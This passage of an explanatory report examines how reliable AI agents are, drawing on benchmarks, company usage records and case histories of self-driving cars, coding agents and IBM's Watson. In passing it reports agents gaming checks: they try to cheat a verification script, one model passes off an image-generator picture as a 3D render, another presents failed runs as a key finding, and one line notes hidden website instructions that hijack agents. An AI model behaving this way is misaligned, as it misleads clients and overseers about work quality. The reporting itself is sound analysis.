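The usefulness of a 50% success rate depends on how long the output takes to check. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours and checking the agent's attempt takes one. Delegating the job then takes five hours of human time on average, one for the check plus a 50% chance of eight more to redo the work. If checking took four hours, delegation would save no time. In general, delegation saves time when the check takes less time than the success rate multiplied by the length of the job. Marcus's objection is therefore strongest where nobody reviews the output before it takes effect, or where reviewing it is nearly as much work as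 doing the job.

METR gives practical reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on choices of method and on any broken tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a failure, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a bug, no model can score above 99%. Even the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% when METR corrected its curve fitting in March (METR, 2026).

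METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That is a reasonable first guess about pace, but on METR's curve the 99% horizon is 7.7 doublings below the 50% horizon, while the 80% horizon is only 2.3 doublings below it.

A small error rate independent of task length would break the pattern without showing up in METR's figures. Suppose an agent ruins 2% of all tasks, even trivial ones, by misreading the instructions, and otherwise follows the half-life model. Its 80% horizon would be 30% of its 50% horizon instead of 32%, a difference too small to detect. But it would have no 99% horizon, because it fails 2% of even the shortest tasks. Both published horizons could keep doubling for years and the agent would still have no 99% horizon. Whether real agents have such an error floor is an open question, though Hamilton thinks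 even the best systems keep some random error.

Some people think fixed thresholds are the wrong standard because human workers don't meet them either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The post projects that models will reach human-level reliability on tasks of all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

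The measure is fragile because it depends on where two shallow curves cross. According to a comment in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes, but the projected date of human-level reliability would move only from early to late 2026. Comparing models with people is fair in principle, but METR's testers had no stake in the project and succeeded on only about half their attempts at tasks longer than a minute. Beating them is therefore a weaker standard than matching the employee a company would otherwise rely on.

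### Testing reliability directly

Everything above infers reliability from a curve. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Princeton University, measured it by running the same tasks repeatedly and under altered conditions. The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative, with a simulated customer and a database of bookings it can change. The group kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

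Each agent attempted every task five times. Twelve measures covered four aspects of reliability:

| Aspect | How the group tested it | What happened as models improved |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Compared results, sequences of actions and costs across the five runs | Little improvement; smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and reworded instructions with typos and abbreviations | Most models already coped with faults and formats; sensitivity to wording varied widely and improved modestly |
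| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | Average confidence came much closer to actual success rates; telling successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Had GPT-4o look for broken rules in the records, such as unauthorized changes to a booking | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common |

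The group's overall score averages the first three and excludes safety, so that good average behaviour can't hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks are easier to do consistently because they allow only a limited set of actions, whereas an agent on the open web that reads a question slightly differently may run a completely different search.

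Most of the apparent conflict between this and METR's finding that 80% horizons have grown as fast as 50% horizons arises because the Princeton measures are meant to be independent of accuracy. Robustness, for example, is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy. The consistency of results on one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent gets a perfect score on a task it always fails, just as it does on one it always solves.

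If an agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks and always fails the rest, its accuracy is 40% and its consistency is 1. Suppose its successor still always solves those 40, and solves each of the others four times out of five. Accuracy rises to 88%, but consistency drops to 0.62. Most customers would prefer the successor. A flat reliability score therefore means that the remaining failures are about as erratic, and in some respects as hard to foresee, as they were two years ago, even if failures have become less common.

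That still matters for products, because a system that can tell when it is likely to fail can pass those cases to a person. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and hands over the tenth it is least confident about. If its confidence ranks the tasks perfectly, it has no failures on the rest, but if its confidence carries no information, its success rate on the rest stays at 90%. Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA some of the most recent were worse than their predecessors at identifying which tasks they would fail.

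Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from that, and two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. A model that always fails the same tasks is easy to work around. They think the required standard depends on whether a person reviews the work, which is how programming assistants became popular despite their mistakes. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be useful if someone checks its work but unacceptable if it works alone.

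The study has clear limits. It used 26 τ-bench tasks, so each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. The researchers ran each benchmark with a single set of agent software rather than with products such as Claude Code or Codex that developers have tuned for dependability. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to judge the safety of much newer models. Where possible, they also chose the settings that make a model's output most repeatable, which may overstate its consistency. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the sample are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the Claude Fable models have improved on them.

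## Results from paid work and from inside AI companies

Unlike most paid work, the tasks in METR's chart and the Princeton study were selected by researchers and can usually be scored by a program. More direct evidence comes from freelance projects, a research group that tried to automate its own jobs, and AI companies that track how their staff use agents.

### Freelance projects and a client's standard

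*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) turns finished freelance work into a benchmark. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the hiring site Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the files that came with it and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

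An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority rates the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring projects against detailed lists of requirements, but design work could meet every requirement and still look unprofessional.

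The judges' 94.4% agreement rate is only weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the AI's work was bad. Two judges who each rejected 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Later results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for the newest model, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Anthropic announcement also puts Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

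| Agent or model | Date of test or release | Automation rate | Successes per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 70 |

The last column is the better guide to pace because a percentage can't keep doubling. The value in that column rose 27-fold in a little over a year, doubling every 2.6 months. At that pace, the automation rate would pass 90% about ten months later. But people who need dependable work have seen much less change. The failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%, and the first nine of reliability requires a failure rate of 10% or less.

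Better models account for only part of the rise. For its 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety ran the models in the coding software their developers sell, gave them more than 30 professional applications and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run. No published breakdown separates the effect of these changes from that of better models, so the 2.6 months describes models and software together.

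The results also show that a time horizon measured on one kind of work can be a very poor guide to performance on another. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, but it succeeded on only 4% of freelance projects with a median length of 11.5 hours. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken the professionals, success didn't fall as the projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. Researchers can't calculate a time horizon from data like these, because the method only works if longer tasks are harder.

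An agent that fails most of the time may still be worth trying if its failures are quick to spot. At a 41.3% success rate, delegating a median project of 11.5 hours saves time on average if checking the result takes less than 4.7 hours. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, the limit would have been 17 minutes. The judges in the original study needed 11.4 minutes on average, but they could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version. A client wouldn't normally have one, so checking may take them longer.

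### Failures that are harder to see

Most of the 2025 failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues categorized the judges' written comments and found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's submissions, missing or cut-off parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some submissions had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another submission, a house looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mainly in sound editing, logos and advertising images, written reports, and code for interactive charts.

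By 2026, a client had to look harder to spot the flaws. Claude Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked convincing at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture made from it. The 3D model was malformed, and GPT-5.5 made the picture with an image generator instead. The picture looked good enough that a client who saw nothing else would have paid for the work.

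The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent, which opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The Center adjusted the agent until its verdicts matched the human acceptance rate for four earlier systems, about 3%. It then tried the agent on newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
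| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track relative progress. But judging this work requires using design programs well, which is one of the things the models do worst. A judge with the same weaknesses as the model it is judging will miss the same mistakes. Better-looking failures also take people longer to check, which uses up some of the time that a higher success rate saves.

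### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff. The first round, in October, gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that each task had a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a model's score was the share it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

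*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly level on the ECI, so an employer who chose between them by that index would have missed this difference.

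A model can meet most of a job's requirements on average and still often fail to meet them all, because errors compound across requirements as they do over the steps of a long task. If a job has ten independent requirements and a model meets each of them 82% of the time, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. It would have to meet each one 93% of the time to have an even chance of meeting them all. Real requirements are not independent, and a person can repair a report that misses two of them. But as Hong and colleagues point out, somebody has to find the mistakes first, and Epoch would have sent back every one of these submissions if it had come from an employee.

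The faults were mostly failures of judgement. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but still drew a chart too crowded to read. In November the models reused existing ideas on research tasks, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to correct themselves.

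Epoch's statement that no model can do any of the tasks partly reflects how it maintains the list. It removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, the remaining ones will always look too hard for models, however many it has removed.

### OpenAI's records of its own agents

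OpenAI has a much larger sample because its researchers use coding agents all day. In 2026 it published two reports on these agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains how the company estimated success. An AI agent reviewed the sessions and classified each task as a success or a failure where it could find a definite outcome, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. Task length is an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Unlike in METR's tests, nobody did the tasks by hand to check these estimates.

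The second report, which has the same main title and the subtitle *The jagged frontier* (2026), came out in November with these results:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are successes without human help. In the September data, a person had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

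In October the agents succeeded on 35% of the longer tasks, more than the 23% they managed in March on tasks half as long. If researchers gave them the same mix of tasks in both months, the task length at which agents succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. This agrees with METR's trend in time horizons, and the data come from work that wasn't designed as a test.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from a change in what researchers delegate. This matters because success depends heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских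 задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. If researchers divided their requests equally between monitoring runs and writing serving code, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring rose to 70% of requests, the success rate would reach 63% without any improvement in the agents.

The requests in each length group could also have become harder, in which case the success rates would understate the agents' progress. OpenAI's September report describes researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using the classification in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Output grew in every category between January and August, although high-level planning remained a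 tiny share. Researchers presumably also learned which requests were worth making, which would make the success rates overstate progress. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

The classifier may also have misjudged some tasks. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted two to three times as much work as people did. Some of OpenAI's tasks are easier to judge, since a training run either starts or crashes. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. Leaving out tasks with no definite outcome also tilts the sample towards checkable work, which models do best.

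### Naam's case that real horizons are minutes long

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these records to argue against the exponential view. He looks at the 80% horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. Inside Google it is about nine minutes, according to a chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Inside OpenAI it is about 16 minutes after some adjustments. People who extrapolate METR's benchmark get much longer horizons. Their rule of thumb is that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI, which implies roughly six hours for Google (41 times longer) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times longer). Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply.

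The following horizons are a rough check based on OpenAI's four success rates. They come from placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's two points.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

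The October figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since Naam corrected for things this calculation leaves out. The growth rates support the claim that the gap is widening. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's models have been gaining 16.4 points a year on the company's version of the ECI. By the rule of thumb, seven months at that rate should have made the 80% horizon 3.8 times as long. At 50% success, though, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones.

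This result is fragile because the 80% horizon is far below the length of the shortest task in either group, so small errors change the estimate a lot. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 31% instead of 35%, the estimate would have doubled to 32 minutes. Naam had finer data, but OpenAI changed its method between September and November, and Google published only one period, so the evidence for a widening gap comes from a single company over a few months. The other figure in the comparison is also an extrapolation, since the highest 80% horizon on the version of METR's chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

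Differences in how well people know the code could explain much of the gap, as Naam partly accepts. METR's times come from people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers in a comparison by Kwa and colleagues. Estimates of human time at OpenAI may assume somebody who already knows the systems. If they do, dividing the 33-fold gap by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of between 2 and 7. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten and objects that the gap is larger. That is true, but dividing by ten leaves less than two doublings for OpenAI and about two for Google. The original scenario of *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, was further off, overestimating real task lengths more than a hundredfold by Naam's reckoning.

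Naam's adjustments matter because people don't write requests the way researchers write benchmark tasks. Some requests are ambiguous or impossible, and sometimes the agent's tools break. Suppose one request in ten is impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent has to succeed on 89% of the others, which makes the measured horizon on the October curve almost three times shorter. If one in five is impossible, the agent would have to succeed on every other request, so it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Naam corrects for these problems and finds that the overall conclusions barely change. The corrected figure is better for judging the model, but the uncorrected one is better for judging a product, because a request that fails for being unclear is still a failure for the user.

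A more basic problem is that task length explains little about whether an agent succeeds. At OpenAI in October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 points, while switching from monitoring a run to writing serving code lowered it by 54. On the Remote Labor Index, length made no difference. When length matters this little, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes hides the difference between work that an agent can do for hours and work that it can hardly do for five minutes. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as the length of job an AI company can hand to an agent, but a horizon of a few minutes doesn't describe what agents can do any better.

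### Fixed tasks and records of use

A benchmark tests every model on the same tasks, so a rise from 15.8% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index can't be the result of clients asking for easier things, as it could be in a company's records. A benchmark can reveal an ability before anyone thinks of using it, whereas records contain only the requests that people considered worth making. Somebody outside the company can also repeat the test.

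Benchmarks leave out the work surrounding a task. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and any other work that involves talking to a client or working in a team. It also excludes back-end programming, because judges can't easily inspect it in a web browser, and this exclusion probably lowers the scores. Its agents hand in their work once, while a freelancer would normally get comments and a chance to revise. OpenAI's records do include vague requests, half-finished code and cases where a colleague steps in after an hour.

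OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily even though the agents often fail. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's use came to $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Infobae reports that in another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These are answers to hypothetical questions from employees of the company that makes the agents, and list prices are not what OpenAI pays. Even so, the same people were using agents that failed on more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. They could do this because they knew the work well enough to notice a bad result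 and start again, which a customer buying a finished product often can't do.

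## Case histories of demos that became products quickly, slowly or not at all

OpenAI's researchers can recognise a bad result, so they get value from agents that often fail. Most products have to work for people who can't spot a bad result, or who spot it too late. Earlier AI products show how long developers took to get from a convincing demo to that standard, and what they spent the time on.

Self-driving cars suggest that making a demo reliable takes decades, coding agents suggest that it takes a year or two, and IBM's Watson suggests that it may never happen. A writer can support any of these conclusions by picking one case. The cases here were chosen to include all three outcomes, so they can't show how common each one is. Companies also publicise successes more than failures, so stalled products are probably more common than they look. The cases are more useful for comparing the conditions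 under which demos became products quickly or slowly.

### Self-driving cars

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. But the two men worked the accelerator and brake, and most of the route was highway. In 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a desert race for vehicles with nobody on board, and the best entry covered 7.4 miles of a course of about 140. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course.

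Google started its self-driving project in 2009. *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, Summify's summary of a talk by one of the project's early engineers, says the team took about a year and a half to meet its first goals, which included driving 100,000 miles and completing ten set routes without human intervention. Dolgov now says that a working demo is at best 1% of the work, and that about 15 years separate that demo from a product at scale.

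Few people in the industry expected self-driving cars to take as long as they did. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. General Motors planned to open a taxi service in 2019 through its subsidiary Cruise. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. It began charging passengers around Phoenix in December 2018, with safety drivers in most of the cars, and opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020. That was ten years after the early demo, and the service covered only some of the city's suburbs. In 2018 Waymo made deals for up to 82,000 cars from Jaguar and Chrysler, but its commercial fleet had about 2,000 cars in August 2025.

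Waymo's mileage then grew exponentially. Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023, and by the end of June 2026 the total was over 270 million. The total doubled eight times in about 41 months, or once every five months on average, a pace similar to that of METR's time horizons. So a product can make little visible progress for ten years and then spread exponentially. Growth had slowed by the second quarter of 2026, when Waymo added about 50 million miles. At that rate, the total takes more than a year to double.

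The safety figures in the table come from three of the company's updates, which compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas and count every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Miles without a driver | Fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths | Fewer crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 92% | 82% |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 94% | 82% |
| 270 million (to June 2026) | 95% | 82% |

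The first row is from an undated Waymo update, the second from Waymo (2026) and the third from Waymo's latest analysis. For March, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries and 707 fewer with any injury. With the percentages, that implies about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 48, and about 155 crashes with any injury where they would have had 862.

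Human drivers have an injury crash about once in 255,000 miles, and Waymo's cars have one about once in 1.4 million. In nines per mile, human drivers are at 5.4 and Waymo is at 6.2. A self-driving car therefore needs more than five nines to be as safe as a human driver.

Rare failures also take a long time to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars have only now covered about that distance. A new version of the software weakens the evidence from older miles. According to Summify, Waymo has rebuilt its system around several new kinds of neural network, and each time it had to avoid making anything worse. It also built backup systems in case a component fails.

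Karpathy thinks every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, while Dolgov says each takes about ten times as much as the one before. If Dolgov is right and the demo took one unit of work, the next two nines take 10 and 100, so the demo is about 1% of the total after three nines. If Karpathy is right, the demo would be 1% of the total only if the product needed a hundred nines. Dolgov's 1% may be a figure of speech, but the two views lead to very different forecasts. Resources that double every year take 3.3 years to grow tenfold, so under Dolgov's rule each nine takes years even for a company growing that fast.

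Waymo did the analysis behind its figures itself, although it also reports crashes to federal authorities and has published peer-reviewed work, some of it with the insurer Swiss Re. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts point to two gaps: the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the worst crashes are rare. The record is good evidence that the cars are safer than people where they operate, but it doesn't show that they could drive everywhere people do.

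The cars also still depend on people. When a Waymo car can't determine what to do, such as which lane to take, it can stop and request help from a remote worker, who suggests a lane or draws a suggested path but doesn't steer the car. Karpathy described this to Patel as moving the person where passengers can't see them. It works because the car can usually detect when it needs help, an ability Rabanser and colleagues found weak in language models. Without that ability, someone would have to watch every car all the time.

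Remote help can be expensive. Kyle Vogt, the head of Cruise, said in November 2023 that remote staff assisted its cars 2 to 4% of the time, and The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every car. A taxi with a human driver doesn't need many more workers than that.

Cruise was also the clearest failure among these companies. By October 2023 it had about 400 cars in San Francisco and seemed close to Waymo in progress. That month, another car hit a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, and General Motors ended the taxi project in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Cruise failed mostly because of one unusual error and its poor handling of that error with regulators.

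### Coding agents

In March 2024, the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Devin fixed about 14% of the problems in a standard set of real software bugs. The programmer Carl Brown reviewed one of the demo videos and found that some of the errors Devin was fixing were in code it had just written. When researchers at Answer.AI tried Devin on 20 tasks of their own, it completed 3 and failed 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive.

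Fourteen months after the Devin demo, GitHub released a coding agent for its Copilot product. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, tried the agent on the code that runs programs written for its .NET platform. Over ten months the agent proposed 878 changes and the team accepted 535 of them, according to a summary on daily.dev. The team puts the success rate at 67.9%, presumably excluding proposals it hadn't decided on. The rate was 84.7% for cleaning up and removing old code, and 54.5% for making code run faster. The success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% once the agent had proper setup instructions. Reviewing code replaced writing it as the main limit on the team's output.

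By the middle of 2026 engineers were using agents to rewrite very large programs. One was Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser and which developers download more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used an Anthropic model to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company that made the model.

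Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, had the agents record them in a guide, and tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. The first full run went wrong within two minutes because the agents kept undoing each other's work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two more copies reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

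The main safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. Sumner merged the new version after 11 days, once every test passed on all six platforms. The rewrite still introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, one line worked in the test version but was missing from the version users get. But the new release also fixes 128 bugs that were in the old one.

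Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics complained the project had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner states that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but this doesn't fully answer a complaint about changed tests. The new version's use in Anthropic's Claude Code is better evidence. Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by getting the installed program to print its Bun version. Startup time improved by 10% on Linux, and Sumner reports that otherwise barely anyone noticed.

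*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes GitHub's similar rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent. GitHub promoted the rewrite as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) clarifies that Toub led the project while teammates built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the work. No person read all 800,000 lines of code.

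| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | More than 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Human work | One engineer supervising | About three weeks of one engineer's time, plus colleagues' work and review |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |
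| Method | Everything at once | 128 separate changes while the product kept shipping |
| Main check | Existing test suite | Existing end-to-end tests |

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) gives the time Toub spent, and *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) gives the number of changes. The comparison with human teams slightly overstates the agents' advantage, because neither company would have paid human teams to do the work. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one by one.

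Engineer's Codex also explains that rewrites suit agents well because the old program is a complete specification, so anyone can check whether the new one does the same thing. The agents mostly miss behaviour that nobody documented. A new product has no such reference, and people often have to use it before they know what they want.

Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* describes an amateur project in which Maurice Heumann used agents to reconstruct the source code of a 2009 shooting game. The first month's code was readable but wrong, with invented logic. The AI reviewer approved it because the reviewer had no objective standard and was persuaded by the other agents' comments. Heumann tried to salvage the code, which took longer than starting again would have. He then added a script that compares every function with the original game byte by byte.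 The agents tried to cheat the script at first, but 83% of the functions now match exactly and the game is playable. The models were much the same throughout, so most of the improvement must have come from the script.

Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* reports that seven people at Anthropic used agents to build a replacement for the system that stores all the company's code, and moved everyone to it, in five months. A comparable project at Google took a larger team more than four years, although it was harder in some ways. Anthropic's project is more impressive than the rewrites because the design was new, but it also relied on skilled engineers who were well placed to understand what the system's users needed.

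Coding agents went from a poor demo to everyday supervised use in a little over a year, and 27 months after the demo they were rewriting software with millions of users. They were still far less reliable than driverless cars. The .NET team rejected about a third of the agent's proposals.

### Agents that operate a computer through its screen

Anthropic released the first widely available model that could use a computer the way a person does, by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse, in October 2024. The usual test is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as spreadsheets, browsers and image editors. These are scores that the developers reported:

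| Release | Model | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% (22% with more steps) |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |

The failure rate fell from 85% to 21% in 18 months, a little over half a nine. Successes per failure rose from 0.18 to 3.7, doubling about every four months. The early part of this rise is only approximate, because the scores from September 2025 onwards are on a corrected version of the test. People scored about 72%, but they were students who didn't know the programs well.

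Epoch AI found in 2025 that about a tenth of the tasks had serious errors, so the scores can't rise much further. It also found that models could do many of the other tasks by writing short programs instead of using the screen, so the score partly measures programming.

Use has grown more slowly than the scores. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC, which found that 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. The survey covers agents of all kinds, so the share of workers using agents that control a screen must be smaller.

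When an agent operates a computer, its mistakes often take effect immediately, unlike mistakes in coding. An engineer can discard a bad change to a program before anybody runs it, but an agent that sends the wrong email or pays the wrong bill has already done the harm. Developers therefore make agents ask before purchases and other important steps, which makes them somewhat less convenient. Websites can also contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that this problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Ordinary test tasks don't include such attacks.

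### Two medical products that stalled

IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in February 2011, and IBM soon began selling the technology as an adviser on cancer treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on its own version and dropped it without using it on patients. A university audit found problems with the project's management, and the hospital had meanwhile switched to a new patient records system that Watson couldn't work with.

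IBM developed another version with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, and hospitals in several countries bought it. In 2018 the news site STAT published internal documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. The doctors had trained the system on at most a few hundred invented patients for each type of cancer, and it largely repeated those doctors' preferences. IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business in January 2022.

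Watson's win showed that IBM could build a system to answer quiz questions, but it was a poor guide to how well the product would work for cancer treatment. A quiz question has one right answer, which is usually written down somewhere, and a wrong answer costs a few hundred dollars. Cancer treatment often has no single right answer, the evidence changes, and the details of the patient matter.

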